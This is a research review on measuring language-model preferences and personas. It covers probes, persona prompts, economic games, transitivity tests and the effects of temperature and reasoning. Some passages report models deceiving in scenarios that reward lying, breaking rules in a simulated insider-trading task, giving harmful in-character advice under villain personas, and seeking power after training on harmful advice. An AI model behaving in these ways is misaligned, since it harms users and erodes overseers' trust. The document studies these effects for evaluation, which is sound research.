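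Alternatively, one agent may play all seven roles and have preferences of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss this possibility in *The Persona Selection Model*, alongside their own account of how models come to have personas. In their account, a network first learns to predict text, which requires simulating the people and characters who appear in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that response. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, and why the effect disappears if the user in the examples asks for insecure code.

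Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system, and all goals belong to the characters it runs. At the other, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple router might choose which persona answers. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to Bob whenever the topic comes up, and neither character would be lying. In a forced-choice study, such a router could fill one row with answers from several personas even though the prompt never changed.

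Gilg and colleagues looked for a fixed set of preferences underneath the prompted personas, in particular one resembling the assistant's. For each pair of these personas, they trained a probe on one and applied it to the other. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities, 0.43 with the target persona's and 0.38 with the assistant's. After they adjusted for both personas in the pair, the predictions were no closer to the assistant's utilities than to those of several other personas, and were closest to the mathematician's.

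The researchers also argue that the probe doesn't simply measure how good a task is by a standard common to all personas. They say that if it did, adjusting for the target persona's utilities would leave almost no correlation with the training persona's. This doesn't follow, because if each persona's utilities were an equal mix of a common standard and its own taste, and the probe measured only the common standard, the correlation after adjustment would still be about 0.58. But the unadjusted averages do count against this explanation. Each persona serves equally often as trainer and target, so a probe for a common standard would match both equally well on average, whereas the actual correlations were 0.67 and 0.43.

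The search therefore makes a hidden assistant unlikely in Gemma's forced choices. It can't rule out an agent whose preferences don't resemble those of any of the seven personas, or one that appears only in other situations.

Other kinds of output show traces of the assistant even when the model is given another persona. Under the evil prompt, Gemma complied with none of the harmful requests in a separate test, and when asked what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play the character. The row for the evil persona therefore describes its choices between tasks better than its other behavior. Adding the preference direction at half the strength used for the choices (0.03) raised compliance to 95% under the evil prompt, but only to 45% for the default assistant.

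Marks and colleagues found signs of the assistant's preferences in text the model wrote as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, one the model likes and one it dislikes. In one example, the model continued the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions, while the model before assistant training typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

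A network with its own preferences would produce this result, and so would an operating system in which the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question. A strong leak should also pull the utilities of prompted personas towards the Assistant's. Gilg and colleagues saw no special pull of this kind, but they studied a different model.

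### Preference or obedience to the prompt

The direction could also track how well a task fits the instructions. The evil prompt asks for cruelty, so a measure of obedience would rise for harmful tasks and look like a preference. Gilg and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against this:

- If the direction increased obedience, pushing it on any task should make the evil persona choose the more harmful option. Instead, the persona chose whichever task the push favoured.
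- Moving the evil prompt to an earlier message barely weakened the steering, which still moved choices from 10% to 90%.
- The probe also worked on the trained Llama characters, which had no persona prompt to obey.
- Some prompts gave conflicting instructions, such as to love mathematics and hate cheese, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe's scores still shifted in line with the model's choices, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.88.

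Together these results make simple obedience unlikely. The steering result is weaker evidence than the others, because a direction that only made a task more prominent would also make the model favour whichever task was steered. The researchers accept that prominence or some form of instruction following could still be the explanation. The probe might also track the network's prediction of what the character would choose, a possibility that Trhlik and colleagues also left open for writing tasks.

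### How much a probe depends on its prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* gives a reason to be careful with any result from a single prompt. It studies evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Each probe direction was the difference between the average activations under two framings, one that announced a test and one that described ordinary use. Six framings of each kind gave 36 pairs, all of which used the same tasks. Each direction was scored on how well it separated new test questions from real user requests.

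Across four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Differences in how models responded to the same framings accounted for much more. The 0.8% is imprecise because it rests on four models, but the model's share was also small in two other model families. Larger models tended to score higher under 21 of the 36 pairs of framings and lower under the other 15, so a researcher who picked one pair could have reported either trend. The directions also changed with the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

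Gilg and colleagues' probe avoids part of this problem. They fitted it to thousands of choices made without a persona prompt, not to a contrast between two framings, and compared personas within one model instead of comparing models. They also refitted it five times, each time leaving out one collection of tasks, and the new directions had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original.

But each of the six prompted personas was tested with only one description. Another description of an evil character could give a correlation well above or below 0.243, and the −0.16 in the earlier report shows that even the sign can change. To measure how much of the assistant's preference direction a persona shares, researchers would need to use several descriptions of each persona and treat wording as a facet, as Hung did with question format.

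## One persona description given to different models

Gilg and colleagues changed the persona while keeping the weights the same. Giving one persona description to different models tests more directly whether the persona is the actor, because if it is, the description should lead to similar choices across models and tasks. Some evidence already supports this, since one persona text shifted many of the same questionnaire answers in the seven models that Bućan and colleagues audited. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this with games, giving three models 24 descriptions of what to care about and inferring each model's priorities from its moves. The broad priorities matched the descriptions on all three models, but their exact balance depended on the game.

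### Three games and four priorities

The model plays each game with a scripted partner, and the prompt includes the partner's rule, such as copying the model's last move. A game lasts one to five rounds. In every round, both players receive 10 tokens and pick a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, and the two returns add up to more than one token.
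- In the collective-risk dilemma, contributions avert a loss. If they fall short of a threshold, both players may lose part of the tokens they kept.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock. More total effort lowers the return on each unit, and the stock can collapse.

The moves also change an environmental score, which the model sees but which never adds to anyone's earnings. Abels and colleagues assume that a model values an outcome according to

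$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E\right\} .$$

$X$ is the model's total earnings, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the environmental score. The weight on money is $\theta_m$. Altruism, $\theta_a$, is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. $\theta_{eq}$ is positive when the model prefers equal earnings and negative when it prefers a larger gap. The absolute values of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to 1.

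The descriptions express different settings of these weights in words. One tells the model that its priority is to do what is best for the environment and that money and equality don't matter, so its target is an environmental weight of 1. Another asks for a balance between the model's own earnings and the environment. One of the 24 descriptions gives no priorities, so it has no target. In a control condition, the model gets no description.

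### Telling priorities from errors

A model that contributes little may care only about its own earnings, or it may overlook the benefits in later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the priorities together with five parameters for imperfect play. These cover how reliably the model picks the better move, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last move and how often it moves at random. The core of the rule is that the probability of a move *a* is proportional to

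$$e^{\beta Q(a)} ,$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected utility of the move, including later rounds, and $\beta$ is the precision.

Suppose a public goods game has one round, and each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A model whose utility depends only on money gains from contributing if $0.8\,\theta_a > 0.4\,(1-\theta_a)$, which means its altruism $\theta_a$ must exceed one third. A purely selfish model loses 4 tokens, or 0.4 units of utility, by contributing all 10. With a precision of 5, it is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely to contribute nothing as to contribute everything, so it still makes generous contributions occasionally.

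This one game can't distinguish an error-prone selfish model from a mildly generous one. Changing the returns can separate the two, because a generous model contributes more when its partner gains more from each token, while a selfish model's errors don't depend on the partner's gain. The researchers used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much the moves varied. They don't claim that theirs is the only way to separate priorities from errors.

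They also estimated priorities from 15 economic choice tests, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient or giving up tokens for an environmental cause. These tests have only one round, and no partner responds.

### How closely the moves matched the descriptions

The table shows the correlation between the intended weights and the estimated ones.

| Model | Games | Elicitation tests |
|---|---|---|
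| Gemma 4 31B | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.85 | 0.84 |

These figures also limit how much the models can differ from one another. If the models depart from the targets in unrelated ways, any two models' estimates would correlate at 0.78 to 0.84 in the games. Even if not, the correlation can't be lower than about 0.56. By this measure, the same description leads to fairly similar play in different models.

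The correlations are a lenient test, however, because many of the targets are extreme. Intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games, so the method barely separated them. The match also depended on the task. For the purely environmental persona, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. Harvesting less can both protect the stock and raise earnings, so some moves in that game don't show which goal has more weight.

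Estimation problems alone can't explain why the estimated priorities differed from the intended ones. In every game, the estimated priorities predicted new moves better, even when the researchers refitted the error parameters around the intended priorities. Some of the differences also recurred across games. For equality, the estimates from one game were usually a better match for the estimates from another, as measured by correlation, than the intended weights were. A combination of model and persona can therefore have stable priorities that the description alone doesn't predict.

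Without a description, the task mattered even more. All three models divided the weight on money about equally between themselves and the other person in the elicitation tests, but gave almost all of it to themselves in the games. In the final round, when they had no later rounds to plan for, the models also earned more for themselves than the elicitation results predicted. Descriptions nearly closed this gap for altruism, where personas with a target of 1 averaged 0.93 in the games and 0.96 in the tests.

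A persona description can be useful even if the model has no stable preferences of its own. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models profiles of how much human participants valued other people's outcomes. The profiles improved the models' match with human play in another game by up to 70%. The researchers attribute this to the models' ability to turn a described preference into moves.

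### The same persona in another story

Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each persona, and their descriptions included the same outcomes that were reported from the games. Vaguer descriptions carry over less well. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) gave three models ten personas based on learning styles. The models played three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. In each game, they could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around.

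The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. That ratio depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose, so their consistency index is better evidence. It measures how a persona's behaviour differs from the average in each story, then correlates those differences between stories. Only five of the ten personas had a positive index on all three models, and the highest average was 0.44. The "confident and decisive" persona scored 0.73 on Llama 3.1 70B but −0.15 on GPT-OSS-120B.

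The personas that carried over best had descriptions that named an available action. For example, "Prefers learning through conversation" led models to talk more in every story. When Wang and colleagues replaced such words in one persona with abstract ones but kept the psychological content, the persona's consistency fell by 95%. This could explain why the priorities in the economic games carried over much better to a different model and game.

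### A character's voice without its behaviour

A model can also speak as a character without acting like that character. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately, each from 0 to 1. *Persona-adoption depth* measures whether the model introduces itself as the character, denies being an AI and stays in character when asked to step out. *Value drift* mostly measures whether it gives harmful advice or misaligned answers to moral questions. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

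In the main tests, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie, using either a system prompt or example answers in the prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort or Stalin. In one version, the persona appeared only when the prompt contained certain tags. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

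| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 example answers | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

All four main methods produced a model that introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with example answers refused, while the one with the full system prompt gave advice in character. A system prompt that gave just the name changed the model's voice, but most of the drift appeared only when the prompt also told the model to answer in character.

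Most combinations of model, persona and method had high depth and low drift, and none had low depth and high drift. This is partly because the drift score counts only movement towards harm, so a model that fully adopts Marie Curie scores near zero even if her persona changes its choices in harmless ways. Thor is a more telling case. This persona emerged when the UK's AI Security Institute studied models that had become misaligned. Berczi and colleagues induced it again with a prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model called itself Thor every time but refused all 40 harmful requests.

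The same Voldemort prompt also affected models very differently. Depth was 0.99 on GPT-4.1 and 0.96 on Llama, but 0.35 on Claude. Claude rarely refused questions about its identity and mostly answered as the assistant. Most combinations have only eight answers per question, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

On GPT-4.1, the system prompt produced a deeper persona than fine-tuning did. A sceptical reader on LessWrong, where the study appeared, pointed to an earlier paper, *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). *Open Character Training* trained three open models on 11 personas and found that these withstood adversarial prompts better than personas created by system prompts or steering. The reader wondered whether model size explained the difference, with a 70-billion-parameter model following system prompts much better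 than an 8-billion-parameter one.

Both results could be right, because the training methods differed and the depth score includes only mild requests to step out of character, not a determined attempt to break the persona. In an earlier comment, Berczi wrote that early experiments suggested fine-tuned personas are more fully "realized", while example answers usually lead to role-play. That comment leaves the question open for system prompts.

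### "You are Claude" on seven models

A follow-up by the same project, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026), used a persona that can be compared with an original. It gave seven models one-line identities such as "You are Claude". In 29 of the 38 pairs of model and borrowed identity, the model accepted the new name at least 90% of the time.

A prompt line telling the model it was Claude had different effects on different models. In scenarios that rewarded lying, the line lowered the deception rate from 69% to 22% in GLM 5.2 but raised it from 74% to 87% in Llama 3.3 70B. Kimi K3 stayed at 1%. GLM's improvement wasn't specific to Claude, since other assistant identities lowered its rate to between 20% and 40%, and a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%. GLM also exaggerated Claude's style, writing "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers as Claude, compared with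 1% for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why questionnaires can move when behaviour doesn't

Studies of personality show the same split between self-report and behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be agreeable, then tried to detect the persona from their answers. In one analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. The same rise in sycophancy, measured by whether the model gave in to a user's opinion on a moral dilemma, multiplied them by only 1.03.

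One reason is that questionnaire items are almost direct questions about the trait, while behaviour in a task is only loosely related to it. The relationship is loose in people too. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) kept only decision tasks on which people's behaviour matched their questionnaire scores, yet the correlations were just 0.21 to 0.54. At best, the questionnaire accounted for about 30% of the variation in behaviour. Most of the 14 models they tested also expressed assigned personas more consistently in questionnaires than in decisions.

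Self-reports and behaviour may also depend on different internal activity. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four small open models with directions meant to represent risk-taking. Directions built from descriptions of a character moved self-reports clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but moved behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in a gambling task moved behaviour in all 16 tests and self-reports only weakly. By combining one direction of each kind, they could make a model report more risk-taking while taking less risk. The direction that partly carried over between Gemma's personas was also built from choices, and it moved choices strongly.

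The directions built from choices kept only 7% of their effect in a second gambling task, so they may represent only a way of playing the first game. The models may have no general risk preference that a persona could change.

### When a persona can have its own row

In a table of choices, a persona label identifies the instruction a model was given. Merging the rows for one persona across models is reasonable only if the models' positions agree closely enough for the study's purpose. In the economic games, personas meant to be selfish averaged 0.05 on altruism and those meant to be generous averaged 0.93, so a study that only needs to separate the two could merge the rows. A study of environmental concern couldn't merge results across games, because the purely environmental persona averaged 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma, far below the 0.76 mean of its three game averages.

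A low variance share for the model isn't enough to justify merging one persona's results across models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in self-reports and the model for 0.3%. Yet the moderate version of the persona averaged 15.7 on Claude and 22.1 on GPT-OSS, and the strong version averaged 25.8 on Llama. The difference between Claude and GPT-OSS on the same moderate persona (6.4) was therefore larger than the difference between GPT-OSS's moderate persona and Llama's strong one (3.7).

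## Repeated answers, temperature and reasoning settings under a fixed prompt

Giving each combination of weights and prompt its own row still assumes that its repeated answers come from one chooser. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes is funnier, which US city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The car questions come from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair many times.

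### Several orderings behind one prompt

Suppose a model draws one of three orderings at random for each question: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Pooling three personas or three voters with these orderings gives the same cycle, but here it arises with the weights and prompt fixed.

Chawla and colleagues look for such patterns with a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then

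$$P(A \text{ over } C) \ge \max\{P(A \text{ over } B),\ P(B \text{ over } C)\} .$$

A single ordering with the same noise on every option satisfies this, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. If each smaller gap gives a win rate of 69%, Bradley–Terry predicts 83% for A over C. In the voting example, A should beat C at least 67% of the time but does so only 33% of the time.

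The researchers averaged the shortfall over all triples of items. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a single noisy ordering fitted to the same data, to see how large a shortfall chance would produce. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained in all eight combinations of wording and option order when they tested each one separately, so pooling different prompts can't explain it. On the Moral Machine questions, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B.

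Chawla and colleagues say the test rejects several models, including Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model. But that model gives each option its own variance, so it can violate the condition even with a single ordering of the options. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 1, 1 and 25. Then A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. A shortfall alone is therefore weak evidence against a single set of utilities.

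A full cycle is stronger evidence, because a Thurstonian model can produce one only by chance. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

To describe such data, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each component *k* has its own list of utilities $u_{ik}$, a weight $\pi_k$ (the share of answers it supplies) and a probability $\alpha_k$ of choosing by coin toss:

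$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{ik}-u_{jk})}}\right] .$$

The *effective number* of orderings is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right) .$$

The effective number of components is 1 when one component accounts for every answer and 5 when five components account for equal shares. For example, the human answers to the Moral Machine split into components of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives about 2.6.

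| Respondent | Effective orderings, Moral Machine |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| Humans | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (poor convergence) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

Choices in the largest human component mostly spare children and pregnant women, while those in the next largest spare doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. When the researchers hid one fifth of the pairs at a time and fitted to the rest, the mixture predicted the hidden pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and the half-lives.

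### From components to actors

Chawla and colleagues call a model a "parliament of thoughts", though they claim only that it behaves as if it held several orderings. Treating each component as a separate actor is doubtful, partly because factual questions produce components too. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took 4.86 effective orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two components and 41st in its largest one, while the city's actual rank is 19th. The researchers call this "structured confusion", which is a more plausible reading than several actors with different views about Denver.

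The number of components also does not track the inconsistency it should explain. Gemma 4's answers to the Moral Machine needed only one ordering, yet they violated strong transitivity by 3.3 points more than chance in the typical fixed condition. DeepSeek's 4.89 components are close to the fitted model's limit of five, and in simulations the method recovered up to four components well but five less accurately. Four of the 28 fits to language models converged poorly.

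The fitted mixtures also pool answers from all the wordings, half of which assign a role, so some of the components may reflect differences between prompts. In the joke task, for example, some prompts tell the model that it is a professional comedian. Only the transitivity test keeps the prompt fixed.

A single chooser can also produce a cycle by comparing options on several criteria. Suppose the three orderings from the voting example are rankings by cost, safety and comfort, and the model always picks the option that is better on two of the three. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A every time. A mixture of orderings can't do this, because no single ordering agrees with more than two of those three choices. For any mixture,

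$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2 .$$

The voting example reaches this limit exactly, while the chooser with three criteria gives a sum of 3.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stay within such limits. They gave five models pairs of short scenarios. Each scenario described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and the models had to pick the worse violation. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders made 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from each model, so the results contain no sampling error.

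A single ordering was consistent with the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but a mixture of orderings fitted only 13. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) explains that a random utility model of paired choices is a mixture of orderings. Chawla and colleagues' mixture therefore couldn't fit the other 47 sets exactly, however many components it had.

This doesn't rule out a mixture as an approximation. If a model picks A over B and B over C, each 99% of the time, a mixture requires it to pick A over C at least 98% of the time. A model that did so 95% of the time would fall below that bound, although its choices clearly follow one ordering. Wasson and colleagues also tested different models than Chawla and colleagues did, and turned reasoning off in all of them.

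Their data show how pooling can make choices look like a mixture. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the test, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed it in every individual set. Averaging tends to pull opposing choices towards 50%, and rates between one third and two thirds cannot break the inequality above.

More data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the components are real, because each answer comes from a separate draw. An equal mixture of the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A gives 50% for every pair, and so does a coin toss. An analyst would need linked answers to distinguish the two, for example answers to all three comparisons in one conversation. Even a real component couldn't have its own row in an ordinary table of choices, because no setting selects it and no label shows which answers it gave. The analyst can keep one row for the weights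 and prompt and report how inconsistent the answers are.

### When temperature changes more than the spread

The analyst can set the temperature, unlike a hidden ordering. For a model that answers immediately, temperature only divides the log odds, so changing it can't move an option from below 50% to above it. If an option does cross 50% by more than sampling error, something other than the spread has changed.

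Most of the evidence shows that the order of the models is stable. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same 225 value dilemmas at two temperatures, and the models' order was largely the same at both. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), a higher temperature made the moral ratings of five OpenAI models less consistent, but their order from most to least consistent didn't change within the range tested.

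*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a simulated insider-trading task. Changing the temperature shifted the share of runs in which a model broke the rules by up to 48 percentage points, while repeated runs at one temperature varied by only 3 to 10 points. For DeepSeek and Qwen models, the rate rose about tenfold or more. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to break the rules at any temperature.

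A large relative increase doesn't require a new position. A choice with log odds of −2.2 occurs 10% of the time at a temperature of 1 but only 1.2% of the time at 0.5, an eightfold difference. A change of 48 percentage points is harder to explain by rescaling, because a rare choice gets close to 50% only at a very high temperature.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) points out that temperature affects the output from its first word, so the text before the choice may account for the rest. A study that only ranks options can therefore often ignore temperature, but one that reports how often a model does something rare has to state the temperature used.

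Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different completions because of how the server grouped requests into batches. In Didenko and colleagues' own study, the typical model still repeated its choice in about 99.5% of runs at temperature zero, so this source of variation is small for forced choices.

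### The same weights with and without reasoning

Reasoning can make a much larger difference than temperature. Kaplan calls each thing he tests an "arm", which he defines as the weights together with the temperature and the reasoning setting. Besides the versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained on all-correct and all-harmful medical advice, he trained nine on mixtures in which 1% to 99% of the advice was harmful. He kept the training questions and the amount of training the same.

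The main test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would turn down extra resources or influence. A reply counted as aligned only if the model declined. The table shows the change in the aligned rate, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice alone.

| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
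| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

An analyst who tested with reasoning on would conclude that harmful training had no clear effect until it made up most of the data, but the same weights show a steady decline with reasoning off.

To measure the noise, Kaplan had every configuration answer every question twice. The true difference between two samples from one configuration is zero, but the measured differences were typically about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 configurations, which is the number expected by chance.

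Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. This threshold was 3.2 points for the 75% version with reasoning on and 8.0 points for the 25% version with reasoning off. The drop of 4.7 points at 25% could therefore be noise, and detecting a change of 5 points with reasoning off would take at least 50 questions. At 75% with reasoning on, the 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero, so the test didn't miss a large change. Readings from different servers varied by up to about 3 points, which affects the reasoning-on column.

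Reasoning raised the correct-advice version's rate of aligned answers from 88% to 97%, which leaves less room for differences to show, but this explains only part of the result. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful advice lowered the log odds of an aligned answer by about 1.7. With reasoning on, the same shift from 97% would have lowered the rate by about 12 points, but the measured drop was 1.2 points.

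The amount of reasoning also matters. In a separate experiment with the 75% version, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens. The drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning, 4.7 points after 256 tokens and 1.7 points after 1,024. When he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the drop was 14.9 points, compared with 22.9 without reasoning in that run. This suggests that merely having text before the answer may matter, though the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

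Kaplan concludes that the harmful training changed the model's disposition and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers. Measurements of the model's internal activity support this. With 75% harmful advice in training, a measure of power-seeking moved 71% as far as it did with 100%. However, these measurements were taken before any reasoning, so they can't show the model's disposition after it reasons. The training examples also contained no reasoning, so the training may mainly have changed how the model answers directly, as Kaplan acknowledges. In that case, neither setting, with or without reasoning, has to be singled out as showing the real model.

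Released models usually show smaller effects. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared refusal rates with reasoning on and off in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and they differed by at most 1.5 points. Didenko and colleagues turned reasoning on in five models, and 90–97% of the choices stayed the same.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in 11 models and measured a trait it calls warm restraint. Three models improved clearly, none got clearly worse, and the average effect was not distinguishable from zero. Large declines appeared only between separately trained reasoning and chat models, whose weights also differed. Kaplan's result may therefore be unusual, since he deliberately trained the model on answers without reasoning. His result still shows that a small effect in one version doesn't guarantee a small effect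 in the next.

### The same model through another program

The program that connects an analyst to a model can also change the answers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values and collected 40 answers to each, half in each option order. It then calculated an index of how firmly a model chose:

$$\text{index} = \text{average of } 2\,|P - 0.5| ,$$

where *P* is the share of answers that chose a given option. The index is 1 if the model always makes the same choice on each dilemma and 0 if it splits every dilemma evenly.

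The score columns below come, in order, from Claude Code, the provider's direct interface (API), and the API with reasoning allowed. A dilemma counts as locked if the model mostly gave the same letter in both option orders.

| Model | Claude Code | API | API with reasoning | Locked dilemmas, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 11, 7, 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 9, 5, 3 |
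| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1, 2, 1 |

Opus looks undecided through Claude Code. On one dilemma, it answered "B" all 20 times in each order of the options, which gives an index of 0 even though its letter never changed. An indifferent model would lock onto one letter in about 6 of the 18 dilemmas by chance. Opus did so in 11, more than chance would easily produce, while Sonnet's 9 could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash locked onto one letter in all 18 dilemmas through one program but in only 4 through the API with reasoning, where its index rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

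Switching from Claude Code to the API changed Opus's choice rates by 31 percentage points on average and reversed its majority choice on four dilemmas. Switching between OpenAI's two routes changed GPT-5.5's rates by less than 1 point, but they shifted by about 25 points when it answered through a third program. No model in the study is therefore known to be unaffected by such switches.

Part of the cause is that a program may add its own system prompt, so an analyst who sends the same question through two programs may not be holding the prompt fixed. Adding a generic AI-agent system prompt to API calls changed Opus's rates by 17 points and Sonnet's by 13. It also eliminated Opus's refusals, which had occurred in 85 of 720 attempts. The generic prompt didn't reproduce Opus's answers through Claude Code, so the exact cause of that shift remains unknown.

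Models also don't always reason when allowed to. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned before 21% of its answers to the Korean prompts and 78% of its answers to the English ones. In a separate test of Claude Opus 5, raising the effort setting from lowest to highest increased the share of answers with reasoning from 0% to 22%, while the index stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. The share of answers in which the model reasoned is therefore more informative than a label such as "reasoning on".

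Some comparisons between models hold across these changes. Haiku chose more firmly than Opus through all three routes and in both languages. The order of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was less stable. GPT-5.5 had the higher index in Korean (0.96 against 0.77) but the lower one in English (0.87 against 0.93), although the English gap is small for a test with only 18 dilemmas.

Disagreements between models from different companies also look more reliable than disagreements within one family. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 chose opposite options on ten dilemmas where both models were at least 10 points from an even split. Opus and Sonnet disagreed on seven dilemmas through Claude Code, but both were that far from an even split on only two of them. But Grok-3 answered through only one route, so its differences from the other models haven't been checked across routes, as Haiku's lead over Opus was.

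### Noise, position and the limits of a row

A model may choose an option more often because it distinguishes the options more clearly or because it needs less reason to choose that one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates these effects in decisions about whether to act. Sensitivity measures how well a model's answers distinguish situations where an action is warranted from those where it is harmful, and the criterion is how strong the case must be before the model acts. On a scale of choices, sensitivity corresponds to spread and the criterion to position.

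Turning on reasoning clearly raised sensitivity in only four models, all with no more than 4 billion parameters. In four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, including Kaplan's Qwen3.5-9B, it moved the criterion towards acting. The criterion did not change in one model and rose slightly in another. Reasoning can therefore reduce the noise in one model and change the position of another.

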